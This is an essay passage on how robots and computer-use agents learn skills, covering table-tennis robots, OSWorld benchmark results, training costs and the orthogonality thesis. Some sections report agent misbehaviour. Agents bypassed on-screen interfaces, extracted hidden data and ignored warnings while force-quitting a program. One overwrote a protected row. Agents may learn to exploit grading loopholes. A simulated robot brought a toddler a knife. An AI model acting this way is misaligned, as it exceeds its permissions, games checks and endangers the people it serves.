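Sony used reinforcement learning to train the strokes entirely in simulation. During training, a second network, the *critic*, estimates how well the rally is going, much as a similar network estimated progress for π\*0.6. Sony gave the critic perfect information about the simulated ball, but gave the policy only the imperfect readings that real sensors provide. The real robot plays without the critic, so it doesn't need the perfect information. Peter Dürr, the project's lead engineer, had not believed that this would work on a physical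 system.

In April 2025, Sony's table tennis robot Ace won three of five matches against elite players and lost both its matches against players from Japan's professional leagues. *Table tennis robot defeats some of world's best players* (Walia, 2026) describes the elite players as competitive athletes who have more than ten years' experience and train about 20 hours a week. By December, Ace had won one of two professional matches, according to Gizmodo's *Watch Sony's AI Robot Compete With and Beat Elite Table Tennis Players*.

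Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) gives the results of the next round, from February to April 2026:

| Opponent | Best world ranking | Outside umpires | Matches Ace won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagao | 195 (women) | No | 100% |
| Shiomi | 32 (women) | No | 75%, then 100% three weeks later |
| Ono | 296 (men) | No | 0% |
| Okano | 179 (men) | No | 100% |
| Kihara | 13 (women) | Yes | 100% |
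| Ryuzaki | 99 (men) | Yes | 33% |
| Igarashi | 211 (men) | Yes | 50% |
| Hirano | 5 (women) | Yes | 100% |

Miu Hirano, a two-time Olympic silver medallist, thought Ace could reach the top ten among women but only about 50th place among men, who have more power and better serves. The results are roughly consistent with her estimate, although each player met Ace only a few times.

Between the two rounds, Sony mostly retrained Ace instead of redesigning it. The company enlarged both networks and added shots from the recent matches to the training data. It also fitted lighter parts and stronger motors, and cut ball-detection time from about 10 to 8.5 milliseconds, so extra training cannot explain all of Ace's improvement.

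Opponents have found some weaknesses. Rui Takenaka, an elite player who has both beaten and lost to Ace, told Sony that when he served with complicated spin, Ace returned the ball with complicated spin, but when he hit a simple *knuckle* serve, which has almost no spin, it returned a simple ball that he could attack (Onmanorama, 2026). Professionals also produce far more spin than Ace can, although Ace hits about as hard. Ace tends to hit the ball soon after the bounce, even where a person would step back. It developed this habit in training without being programmed to, and Dürr thinks it may limit the variety of Ace's shots.

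All eight professionals were playing Ace for the first time. DeepMind's matches suggest that opponents might do better once they are used to a robot, but Shiomi did worse the second time she played Ace, though Sony may have improved it in the meantime.

Humanoids are some way behind at table tennis. At August's World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, the table-tennis robots had no cameras of their own and relied on ten around the table, according to Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026). By then, two humanoids had managed a rally of 77 strokes, the Beijing newspaper 新京报 reports in *对打几十拍，机器人练成了乒乓球能手* (2026). Xinhua's *AI vs. AI* (2026) shows two robots reaching 142 strokes at a Shanghai trade fair in November. Robots can keep a rally going by sending each other easy balls, so these numbers measure consistency more than competitive skill.

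The newspaper reported that the winning team, from Peking University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, had developed its software on an arm that slid along a rail, and took only about ten days to move the software to a humanoid. The runners-up, from the University of Hong Kong, had recorded more than 100 hours of human coaches and professional players. Their robot moved its feet and varied its strokes, while some of its rivals hardly used their legs.

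### Years of practice as hours of computing

D'Ambrosio and colleagues trained their basic policies for about 2.4 billion steps across 6,000 parallel simulators. If each step represents 20 milliseconds of play, that is a year and a half of continuous play, or a little over two hours per simulator at normal speed. Specialising a policy, for instance to hit harder or to aim left, took another 0.3 to 1.2 billion steps. With 10,000 matches running at once, S1's 140 years would take about five days.

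Simulated practice is much less efficient than human practice. An elite player who trains 20 hours a week for ten years practices for about 10,400 hours. DeepMind's basic policies had about 13,300 hours of practice and became part of a robot that plays at an intermediate level. S1 had more than a hundred times as many hours as the elite player. Developers can accept this because a simulated hour costs little and they can copy the finished policy to any number of identical robots.

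They can make this trade only if the simulator is accurate enough and a program can score millions of attempts. Table tennis meets both conditions unusually well. A few equations describe a ball in flight, and a program can easily check whether it landed on the table.

Even so, Sony's engineers did not discover until Ace played stronger opponents that their simulator exaggerated air resistance on very fast shots. Smashes that landed on the simulated table flew past the end of the real one. Real matches therefore remained part of the training, as they did at DeepMind, but they served to correct the simulator rather than supply all the practice.

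Greasing the thread that held the Glasgow team's sapphire crystal does not meet the first condition. The experimenters could measure success precisely, but nobody has equations for how a film of skin grease behaves under a vibrating crystal. Cell culture does not meet it either, because a useful simulator would have to predict how living cells respond to rough handling or a contaminated pipette. Cloth is a borderline case, since the agent that practised on a crude simulated towel still needed practice with a real one. Simulated camera images must also be realistic, or a program trained in the simulator may fail, as Claude's charger program did.

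Other skills don't suit this kind of training because a program can't judge the result. When a robot helps someone into a coat, for example, only that person can tell whether it was comfortable. A developer could train a second network to predict people's judgements, but would first have to collect them. A policy that practises against that network for simulated years may also find movements that score well but hurt. The robot would also need a simulated person to practise on. Self-play avoids this need in sport by using a copy of the robot as the other player, but a copy of the robot can't stand in for the person being dressed.

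Faster computers do little to reduce the real-world practice that skills like these require, and developers still have to pay for demonstrations and trials on real robots.

### A slow planner and a fast policy

Engineers usually divide a real-time skill between a planner that runs occasionally and a policy that runs all the time. For each incoming ball, the planner in DeepMind's table tennis robot picked one of 17 small policies, such as a forehand aimed to the left. That policy then moved the arm 50 times a second until the next ball. The planner could not change its choice mid-swing, because the new policy would have started from an arm position it had never practised.

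In *From Hitter to Player*, Dong, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how much choosing where to aim helps a robot win at table tennis. They first trained a simulated G1 humanoid to send the ball to any chosen spot, improved this skill in rallies between two robots, and then froze it. They then used self-play to train a small planning network to choose one of nine target areas for each stroke. In simulated matches, both players used the same frozen skill, so only their choice of targets differed. The trained planner won 89% of points against a player that always aimed for the centre, 82% against one that aimed at random, and 73% against one that always aimed away from its opponent.

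The last of these, the kind of advice found in a beginner's manual, was the best of the three simple rules, but it still lost nearly three in four points to a planner that had learned from play. The real robot, using the same frozen strokes, completed 11-point games against a recreational player.

Text should help a planner more than it helps a policy. DeepMind's team took a coach's advice on which skills to train, and Takenaka's discovery about knuckle serves can be stated in one sentence that any future opponent of Ace can read. None of the planners in these robots is a language model. A language model would be too slow to choose each stroke, but it could set tactics between points or games, much as a human coach does.

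A planner also needs data on what its own policies can do, which no book contains. D'Ambrosio and colleagues tested each policy on 28,000 simulated balls, ten times each, and corrected the results with 91 to 257 real ones. The correction was necessary because the policies did worse on the real table. The policy the robot used most in rallies, a fast backhand, landed 70% of its shots in simulation and 41% against people, though the people sent it harder balls.

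The fast policies in the table-tennis robots take in quantities such as the ball's position and the joint angles, and no text. They are also very small. DeepMind's have about 10,000 parameters each. Ace's, which beats professionals, has 4.5 million, roughly a nine-hundredth as many as the language model inside π0.7. Written knowledge contributed to these policies only before training, when engineers used the laws of motion and the rules of the game to build the simulator and the scoring.

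Words may also be a poor way to guide a policy on a new task. 量子位 reports that S1 succeeded 66% of the time on tasks it had not seen before after watching one video of a person, compared with 9% for a VLA given only a written instruction. Ordinary fine-tuning took about 380 demonstrations to match the single video. The robot sometimes had ten minutes or more for these tasks, which included making pancakes and repotting plants, so the written instruction's disadvantage had little to do with speed.

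## Computer-use agents on desktop software

Using office software, unlike playing table tennis, takes no balance, strength or sense of touch, and manuals, help pages and forum answers describe it in great detail. Yet in 2024 the best *computer-use agent*, a model that operates ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, completed only about one in eight tasks on a test where people completed almost three in four. By August 2026 the best model was completing about six in seven.

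### From screenshot to click

The agent receives the user's request and a screenshot. It picks an action, such as typing a word, pressing a key or clicking, and writes it as a short command. For a click, the command includes the position in pixels from the left and top of the screen. Ordinary software carries out the command and sends back a new screenshot. The agent then has to check whether the action worked before it chooses the next one.

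A full-HD screen has about two million pixels, and a button 24 pixels square covers 0.03% of them. A manual can give the button's name and menu, but not its position, which depends on the window size, the program version and what the user opened last. An early model could therefore list the steps for adding a chart correctly and then click just beside the button. Researchers call the missing ability *grounding*, which means matching a name or description to a place on the screen.

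*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the test, found that models struggled mainly with grounding and with *operational knowledge*, meaning how particular programs behave. Text can supply operational knowledge, such as the fact that a spreadsheet filter hides rows without deleting them, but grounding needs a different kind of help. Xie and colleagues also tried drawing a numbered label on every control so that the model could name a number instead of a position. The red cursor that helped language models control a robot arm worked on a similar principle.

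The best evidence that early agents had more knowledge than they could use comes from pairing two models. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, lists OpenAI's o3 as completing 23.0% of tasks alone and 51.0% when paired with Jedi-7B, a small model trained to find the control that a description refers to. Another system built around o3 reached 56.0%, and neither system could run code. Both systems also organised o3's work in other ways, so finding controls more accurately may not explain the whole gain. But o3 itself did not change, so it must already have had much of the knowledge it needed.

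Raising the limit from 15 to 100 actions per task helped some agents much more than others. o3 rose from 9.1% to 23.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 42.9% to 62.9%, but Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a general model for images and text, rose only from 4.4% to 5.0%. Extra actions are useful to an agent that can tell when a click has missed and try something else, but Qwen2.5-VL-72B evidently lacked something that they could not make up for.

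### From 12% to 86%

OSWorld has 369 tasks in web and desktop applications, some of which involve several programs. For each task, one script prepares the computer, for instance by opening a particular document, and another examines the result afterwards. At the launch in 2024, people completed 72.36% of the tasks and the best model 12.24%. In July 2025 the organisers repaired faulty tasks and renamed the test OSWorld-Verified. The later rows in this table come from that version and count only agents that worked through the screen:

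| Date of result | Model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Best model at launch | 12.2% |
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% |
| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% |
| April 2026 | Holo3 | 80.4% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |

The first row and the human score come from the original version, before the repairs, so they are not exactly comparable with the other rows. Most of the results are from a single run. With about 360 tasks, Fable 5's score of 86.0% has a margin of error of nearly four percentage points, so it was not clearly better than Claude Opus 5, which scored 83.4% on the same day. None of this casts doubt on the overall rise of more than 70 points.

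The median OSWorld task takes a person about two minutes, and the instructions usually contain everything needed to do it, so OSWorld results are not enough to conclude that agents have become better than people at office work.

### What training closed the gap

OpenCUA, a project of the University of Hong Kong and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is the most useful public example of how a model acquires this skill. The team recorded people doing more than 20,000 tasks on Windows, macOS and Linux computers, then added written reasoning to the recorded steps. It fine-tuned Alibaba's models on this data and other material, such as labelled screenshots. According to Yutori, the 32-billion-parameter model completed 3.9% of the tasks before fine-tuning and 34.8% after, while the 72-billion-parameter model went from 5.0% to 45.0%.

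If the average recording lasted two to five minutes, the demonstrations total roughly 700 to 1,700 hours. One person could record that much in less than a year of full-time work, although setting up the tasks and checking the recordings would take extra time. All the tasks shared these demonstrations, and nobody collected a separate set for each test item.

The starting model also mattered. Allowed up to 100 actions, OpenCUA scored 26.6% with 7 billion parameters, 34.8% with 32 billion and 45.0% with 72 billion. The largest version came out some months after the others, so its training may have differed. A 7-billion-parameter version built on an older Alibaba model scored 23.1%, slightly below the 26.6% of the version built on that model's successor. A starting model that understands pictures and documents better seems to learn more from the same demonstrations.

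Recordings of skilled people contain few mistakes to learn from, so developers also let agents practise, as Physical Intelligence did with its robots. ByteDance trained UI-TARS-2 by reinforcement learning on thousands of *virtual machines*, which are simulated computers running real software, and it scored 53.1%. To train EvoCUA, the Chinese company Meituan used software to generate practice tasks and the programs to check them. The agent learned from its successes and failures in tens of thousands of practice runs, and scored 56.7%. A smaller version with 8 billion parameters scored 46.1%, about the same as an OpenCUA model nine times its size. EvoCUA also started from newer models, so practice does not explain all of the improvement.

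Holo3, from the French start-up H Company, shows that using a computer doesn't require an enormous model. It has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion at a time. H Company trained it specifically to operate computers, and in April 2026 it ranked above every general-purpose model on the screen-only list.

General-purpose models have since learned the skill. Qwen2.5-VL-72B performed very poorly on these tasks in July 2025, but Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Plus completed 73.3% of them in May 2026. The test's organisers call Qwen 3.7 Plus a *general model*, meaning that using a computer is one of many things it can do when prompted. The label doesn't mean that the model learned to do so without training. Alibaba may well have used far more recordings and practice than OpenCUA did, as part of the model's general training.

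The amount of training used for the leading models is not public. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* credits advances in computer use and "targeted training for professional environments", but does not give the number of recordings, practice environments or attempts. It is possible to estimate how much training it took to get from 5% to 45%, and to say something about the methods that reached 57%, but the amount needed for the last 30 points is unknown.

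### Tasks that take an hour and a half

By mid-2026, OSWorld-Verified could no longer distinguish the best agents very well. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and its collaborators, replaced it with 108 longer tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as on the original test. Claude Opus 4.7, taking one action at a time, needed an average of 318 actions per task.

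In one task, the agent must submit an expense claim. It reads a guide to the claims system, finds receipts in an email account, and matches them to charges on a bank statement. The form requires an employee number that appears only in an old report. While the agent is working, a new email arrives that changes what it should claim. Some of the evidence is inconsistent, and the agent should ask the user about it before submitting. The organisers built working copies of 31 web services for such tasks, and a language model plays the user.

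A program checks an average of 27 separate points in each task. According to Epoch AI, the *partial* score is the average share of points that the agent got right, and *full* completion is the share of tasks in which it got every point right. Even an agent that got each of 27 independent points right 95% of the time would fully complete only a quarter of the tasks.

Steel.dev keeps a leaderboard that combines the organisers' results with those of AI companies:

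| Model | Who ran the test | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Organisers | 41.5% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Organisers | 49.5% | 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Organisers | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 62.7% | 27.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 68.3% | 31.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 66.9% | 32.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, offline tasks only | 72.6% | Not given |
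| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, modified tasks and grading | 77.9% | 41.7% |

The last two rows are not directly comparable with the others or with each other. In Anthropic's comparison, as reported by the AI software company Vellum, Claude Opus 5 scores 75.4% partial and 39.6% full. Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark, got results seven or eight points lower for the same model, so differences of that size between models from different developers mean little. Even in Snorkel's run, full completion has risen by about half since June, which is too large an improvement to explain this way.

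Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are not on the leaderboard, but Fable 5.2 has probably moved further ahead. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 scored 51.4% on a test of business automation. OpenAI reports that Fable 5.1 scored 31.4% on AutomationBench, which is apparently the same test.

Agents have also become faster. In OpenAI's simulation of task times, GPT-6 Astra needed roughly 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol roughly 75. Both times are below the human median, although OpenAI excluded tasks that need the internet. A fast agent that completes a third of its tasks can still take up its user's time, because someone has to check which tasks it completed.

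### Lost constraints and hidden state

Agents can now usually find the right control on a screen. GPT-6 Astra scores 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests locating controls in screenshots of professional software. In recordings of agents at work, *OSWorld 2.0* found that they forgot conditions the user had set, missed information that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and submitted work without checking it. It concluded that basic clicking and coding were no longer the main problem.

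The agents had the most trouble with *hidden state*, which is information about the situation that the instructions don't contain and the current screen may not show. In a task about purchase orders, a chat message overrides an earlier rule while the agent is reading a different request, and another message then changes the budget and the permitted suppliers. Claude Opus 4.7 filled in the spreadsheet correctly but missed one manager's approval. Other agents kept following the plan they had made before the messages arrived.

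All the models spent less than 7% of their activity noticing and repairing their own errors. Any of them could explain that a careful employee checks an expense claim before sending it, and their training text must contain that advice many thousands of times. This failure is less like missing a button on the screen than like the failure of Ryle's stupid chess player, who can recite the maxims of good play but still plays badly. The models in Butter-Bench had a similar weakness when they drove away before anyone had taken the butter.

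Agents have more to remember on longer tasks, and they complete fewer of them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed between 20% and 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison completed any task that takes a person over 163 minutes. Length is only part of the difficulty, since 44% of the tasks that a person finishes in under half an hour were hard for the agents and only 11% were easy.

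Some of these short tasks require quick reactions or precise visual judgement. One booking website has an advertisement that drifts across the page. If its close button is 30 pixels wide and moves at 50 pixels a second, a click aimed at the centre will miss after 0.3 seconds. The agents read the page correctly and chose the right button, but they took much longer than that to respond. The same slowness prevents language models from controlling a robot's legs, but only 6 of the 108 tasks involve anything that keeps moving.

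Agents also made mistakes that come from not knowing a trade. Given an engineering drawing of a bracket, they produced a plausible model in the design program FreeCAD, but its dimensions were wrong. In a video-editing task, they worked from still frames and lost the timing of the transitions. Knowing where the menus are would not prevent these mistakes, and a person who had never used a design program would need to learn some engineering as well as the software.

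The conclusion about forgotten constraints depends on subjective judgements, made from the recordings, about what went wrong. A more direct test would give an agent an accurate, constantly updated list of the user's conditions, change nothing else, and measure how much its score rises. OpenAI has introduced something similar in its coding product, Codex, where Astra can keep notes during a long job and search its earlier work. The company also reports that Astra is better than previous models at taking in new requirements without dropping old ones. That would help to explain its higher score on OSWorld 2.0, but the announcement gives no separate measurement of the notes' effect.

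### The route round the screen

To rename 300 photographs by date, a person without programming experience might click on each file in turn. A model can rename them all with one line of code, without having to find any of the files on the screen. A robot that runs a program written by a language model avoids some practice in the same way.

*Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026) measured how far this approach goes. It placed two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, inside the OSWorld-Verified computers in May 2026 and gave them the usual requests. They had no special system for controlling the screen and worked mainly through the *command line*, where a user types instructions instead of clicking:

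| Model | Through the screen | Through the command line | Command line, after an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 54.0% | 71.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.0% | 49.9% | 68.5% |

At least half of a test designed to measure skill with the screen thus did not require that skill. The audit added about 18 points to each result, but there are no audited scores for the screen. If the same audit also raised the screen scores, the advantage of using the screen would be larger than the seven to ten points in the table.

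For a user who only wants photographs renamed, it makes no difference whether an agent uses the screen or runs code, but it matters to anyone trying to find out what a model has learned. The leaderboard sensibly marks which agents could use code. The highest score, 90.2%, belongs to an agent that could. Claude Fable 5 reached 86.0% without that option, so models have learned to use a screen as well as to avoid it.

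Bypassing the screen also fails in some places where using it would have worked. In the OSWorld 2.0 tests, GPT-5.5 did 78% of its work through code, files and direct connections to programs, while Claude Opus 4.7 split its work evenly between those and the screen. On the purchase orders, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row. When a task called for a specific animated transition in a presentation, it produced a series of still pictures instead. Both results resembled the right one but lacked a property that the application would have preserved.

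Users may object to the detour for other reasons, including that on-screen warnings protect them only if the agent uses the visible interface. Across 216 recordings of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, the agents bypassed that interface in about a third of tasks, and in about 14% they extracted information that the application hid from view. One agent repeatedly force-quit an office program and ignored its warnings about recovering documents.

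### Why software was quicker to master than shirts

A virtual machine can return to its exact starting state in moments, so an agent that deletes the wrong file does no lasting harm. Developers can also run hundreds of copies at once. After the July 2025 repairs, a complete run of OSWorld took less than an hour, including preparing and grading more than 360 tasks. By contrast, someone had to put the laundry back in the basket after every attempt by Xiaomi's robot.

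Checking is just as easy when the result is a file. A script can open the spreadsheet and compare a cell with the correct value, which is simpler than judging whether a shirt is neatly folded. Checking the cell gives reinforcement learning a clear score after every attempt.

An agent practising in a virtual machine uses the real program, such as LibreOffice, whereas a simulated towel only approximates a real one. The agent's habits therefore carry over to the user's computer without correction. Websites are less convenient because agents usually have to practise on copies of them, and *OSWorld 2.0* warns that agents may learn to exploit peculiarities of those copies.

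Finally, almost all software shares one interface. A click is the same action in a banking website and a music editor, and programs have used similar menus, buttons and scroll bars for decades, so learning to click a small button helps with nearly every task people do at a desk. Robots have no equivalent shared interface, because the grip that suits a mug doesn't suit a shirt, and a new arm can require a different grip for each. Most desktop programs also wait for the user, so a model can usually take several seconds to decide without hurting its performance.

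Long tasks have fewer of these advantages. Two people had to complete every OSWorld 2.0 task independently to check that the instructions and grading were fair. Language models grade about 12% of the total score because no simple script can judge an edited photograph or the tone of an email. Loopholes are also harder to exclude. If a task asks for the shortest walking route but the checker tests only the places along the way, a driving route will pass, and an agent trained against that checker will learn to submit driving routes. One run of the 108 tasks cost about $2,750 with GPT-5.5 and $7,800 with Claude Opus 4.8, so running them hundreds of times for practice would be expensive even for a large company.

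## The training compared, and its bearing on the orthogonality thesis

Skild's robot footballer practised one sport for more than 140 simulated years, while GR00T 2 learned most of its new tasks from less than three minutes of recordings. The table compares these cases with the others. In the last column, *real* practice means the learner tried the task itself outside a simulator, *recorded* means it learned from recordings of performances, and *simulated* means it practised in a simulator.

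| Skill and learner | Shared training | Training for the new task | Success | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture, novices with language models | A lifetime of handling objects | Up to 156 hours in the laboratory | 69% of people | Real |
| Three packing, folding and servicing tasks, GEN-1 | Over 500,000 hours | About 1 hour each | 99% of attempts | Recorded and real |
| Four household and office tasks, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Over 110,000 hours | Under 10 hours each on average | 75% of attempts | Recorded |
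| Fifty tasks, GR00T 2 | About 437,000 hours | Under 3 minutes each | 95% of attempts | Recorded |
| Ten short tasks, GEN-1.5 | More than eight months of computing | 5 minutes each | 83% of attempts | Recorded |
| Folding T-shirts with heavy arms, π0.7 | Many tasks on several robots | None with those arms | 80% of attempts | Recorded |
| Eight tasks with two arms, programs by Claude Opus 5.5 | A language model's general training | Demonstrations and some hours of development | 92% of attempts | All three |
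| Ten humanoid tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra | A language model's general training | Five practice episodes each | 61% of attempts | Simulated |
| Table tennis, Google DeepMind's arm | None | About 13,300 simulated hours and 14,200 real rally balls | 13 of 29 matches | Simulated and real |
| Football, Skild's S1 | Video, gloves, simulation and teleoperation | Over 140 simulated years | Not published | Simulated |
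| Desktop software, largest OpenCUA model | General training and roughly 700 to 1,700 hours of recordings | None for each task | 45% of tasks | Recorded |
| Desktop software, Claude Fable 5 | Not published | None for each task | 86% of tasks | Not published |

Ranking these rows by hours would be misleading, because an hour of recordings takes an hour of somebody's working time, whereas a company can run thousands of hours of simulated table tennis at once and pay only for the computing. The success column also mixes different measures. The 69% for cell culture is the share of people who succeeded at least once over 39 sessions. A robot with a one-in-ten chance of success on each attempt would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 39 attempts. DeepMind's 13 wins depend on the skill of the 29 people its robot played.

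The shared training is also incomplete in several rows. Xiaomi's 110,000 hours leave out what its starting model, Qwen3-VL, had already learned from text and images. For the leading language models, nobody outside the companies knows how much of the general training involved robots. Playground compared 21 language models and found that those with better coding scores were usually better at controlling robots, with a rank correlation of 0.81. GPT-6.2 Astra is an exception, rating 382 points higher at robot control than its coding scores predict. An extra 400 points on this scale means ten times the odds of beating a rival, so its odds are about nine times as good as expected.

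Playground suggests that AI companies have started to fine-tune their models specifically for robots, although its public results cannot confirm this. 易 reports that OpenAI had merged its robotics team into its core model team by mid-November, which would be consistent with such fine-tuning. If Playground is right, Astra had a large amount of robot training, which the table cannot show, in addition to its five practice episodes.

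Comparisons within a single experiment are much safer. Xiaomi's model and π0.5 learned from the same task data, and GR00T 2 attempted the same 50 tasks with zero, one and five demonstrations. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* describes an experiment that held the task data at 5.6 hours and varied only the pretraining. Success rose as the pretraining grew. Different people had collected the pretraining data and the task data in different places, so the improvement could not have come from seeing the test rooms during pretraining.

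### What an average task costs

Suppose developers spend S hours on training that serves N tasks, and each new task then needs a further m hours. The average cost per task is S/N + m. With S = 500,000 hours, roughly GEN-1's recordings, and m = 1 hour, a thousand tasks cost 501 hours each and a million tasks cost 1.5 hours each. The other values of m below come from GR00T 2 and from Xiaomi's two datasets:

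| Number of tasks | m = 3 minutes | m = 1 hour | m = 10 hours | m = 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500.05 hours | 501 hours | 510 hours | 540 hours |
| 100,000 | 5.05 hours | 6 hours | 15 hours | 45 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 0.55 hours | 1.5 hours | 10.5 hours | 40.5 hours |

If a robot does a thousand tasks, the shared training accounts for nearly all of the training hours, so m hardly matters. At a million tasks, the total depends almost entirely on m, unless m is very small. Shared and task-specific training take the same number of hours when N = S/m, which is 500,000 tasks at one hour each but only 12,500 at 40 hours each. A million tasks at 40 hours each would take 40 million hours of recordings, 80 times as much as the shared training.

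The same arithmetic helps to assess Beren Millidge's argument that full generality takes prohibitive resources. If a specialised robot with no pretraining needs m₀ hours for each task, the shared training saves time overall once N exceeds S/(m₀ − m). With m₀ = 100 hours and m = 1, that is about 5,050 tasks. The true value of m₀ is uncertain. Generalist reports that robots without pretraining succeeded 19% of the time, but not how much more data they would have needed to reach 99%. If recording costs a plausible $20 an hour, half a million hours cost $10 million. A laundry could not justify spending that on one robot, but it is hardly prohibitive for a large company.

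Most users will not have to supply any of the shared training themselves. NVIDIA has already published 100,000 hours of first-person video and, according to 易, plans to release GR00T 2's weights and code in December. Anybody who downloads the model gets the result of its 437,000 hours and has to supply only m. Whether an existing planner could take up a new goal therefore usually depends on m, since somebody else has already supplied S.

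The model crudely treats m as the same for every task and independent of S, although the experiments suggest that m falls as S grows. Generalist goes further in its announcement of GEN-1.5, arguing that beyond some amount of pretraining "the cost of adaptation becomes negligible". That may be true of opening jars and zips, but the test tasks were short, and the skills GEN-1.5 learns from a single example are more brittle than those it learns by fine-tuning.

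The published hours also leave out preparation, such as setting up the scene and putting things back between attempts. With m at three minutes, preparation could easily take longer than the recording.

For some tasks, m is not yet known. In Artificial Analysis' test, five practice episodes were not enough for any model to get one item of laundry into the washing machine, and nobody has established whether 50 or 5,000 would have been. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Sol, the next-best models after GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 43 and 41 of their 100 episodes, so they too had plenty left to learn. We also have no figure for a robot that greases a sapphire crystal's thread, assembles DNA from a list of goals, or helps somebody into a coat. Nor do we have one for the longest office tasks, because no agent in the original OSWorld 2.0 comparison completed any of them.

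### The price of reliability

All these values of m are for a particular success rate, and a higher one costs more. GR00T 2's results allow a rough calculation. Its failures fell from 29% with one demonstration to 5% with five, so five times the data cut failures nearly sixfold, a little better than in proportion. If failures went on falling in proportion to the data, higher reliability would stay cheap. If they fell only with the square root of the data, as they do in some learning problems, it would soon become expensive:

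| Success rate | Failures fall in proportion to data | Failures fall with the square root of data |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 99% | 15 minutes | 75 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2.5 hours | 125 hours |

The right-hand column may be more accurate for the bottom rows of the table, where rare situations cause most of the failures. GEN-0's highest success rates appeared only when Generalist combined a lot of pretraining with a lot of task data, which also suggests that high reliability takes both. If each task takes 125 hours of data, the average cannot fall below 125 hours per task, even across a million tasks.

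But a developer has other ways to make a robot reliable. GEN-1 learned partly from its own attempts, and GR00T 2 failed less often when a general reasoning model monitored for dropped parts. Such a recovery procedure serves many tasks, and much of its cost therefore belongs in S.

How reliable a robot needs to be depends on what it's used for. Folding 95 shirts out of 100 is fine at home but a nuisance in a factory. Two goals can therefore call for the same skill but take very different amounts of effort to achieve.

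### Costs of tasks and costs of final goals

The objection to orthogonality is that a system's competence depends on what it is trying to do. A system trained to fold boxes, for example, can't culture cells. If competence depends on the goal, a designer can't choose an agent's intelligence and its goals separately. Millidge's argument about specialisation lends some support to this objection, as does *Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis*, which ties intelligence to a particular body.

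The objection wrongly treats a task as a final goal. Folding is useful whether an agent wants to earn money, help in a hospital, or have neat shirts for their own sake. An agent with any of these goals needs the same hour of robot data to learn to fold, and once it has learned, it can switch between the goals without another demonstration.

One can write this as a formula. Let K be the set of skills an agent already has. A plan p for achieving a goal G needs various skills, and each skill i that is missing from K costs mᵢ to acquire. The extra training that G requires is then

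C(G) is the minimum, over all plans p that achieve G, of the sum of mᵢ over the skills i that p needs and K lacks.

Suppose a laundry robot needs one hour of data to learn to fold and ten to learn to load the machine. It needs 11 hours of data to take up laundry as a goal. If its owner then gives it the goal of supplying a shelter with clean shirts, which uses the same two skills, it needs no more data. A third goal, repairing clocks, shares no skills with the first two, so the robot needs the full amount of data for it. The data needed for several goals is the total for each distinct skill they involve, counted once, which can be far less than the sum of what the goals would need separately.

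Part of GEN-1's first hour of training went to learning to use the robot's hands, which isn't specific to any one task. Fine-tuning GEN-1.5 on different tasks changed its parameters only slightly, and in a different direction for each task, as one would expect if most of the skill was shared and each task added a small piece.

Generalist also put two separate demonstrations into the model's memory, one of unzipping a pencil pouch and one of taking money out of it. The robot did both in sequence, including the hand movements between them, which had not been demonstrated. That combination required nothing beyond the two demonstrations. This won't hold for every combination, since Xiaomi's model did much worse at new sequences of kitchen skills than at the individual skills.

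Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of aliens who pay for paperclips supports the same distinction, because an agent that wants the money has to learn the same things as one that wants the paperclips. To show that a final goal itself requires extra training, researchers would have to compare two agents that need to do exactly the same things for different reasons, and find that one needs more practice. Nobody has run that experiment with robots. GEN-1 and GR00T 2 would not be suitable for it, since they carry out tasks and have no obvious final goals to vary.

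Learning to recognise success is a more interesting candidate for training that only some goals require. As Generalist's *GEN-1* points out, success in robotics is "ultimately user-defined" and includes what the robot should avoid doing. The model sometimes shakes a bag to settle the contents, which helps with clothes but might break eggs. An agent that wants its user to be comfortable has to learn to recognise discomfort, unlike an agent that wants to win at table tennis. But a robot that dresses people only because its owner charges for the service would need the same training, because the training depends on the result the robot has to produce, whatever the reason for wanting it.

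Experiments by Bhamidipaty and colleagues make goals and skills harder to distinguish in practice. They tested the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday situations, first through written scenarios and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. In writing, the models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless. With the robot, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers attribute such failures largely to models misunderstanding their surroundings. An observer who saw only the robot might conclude that the model did not care about the child, even though it had given the right answer in text.

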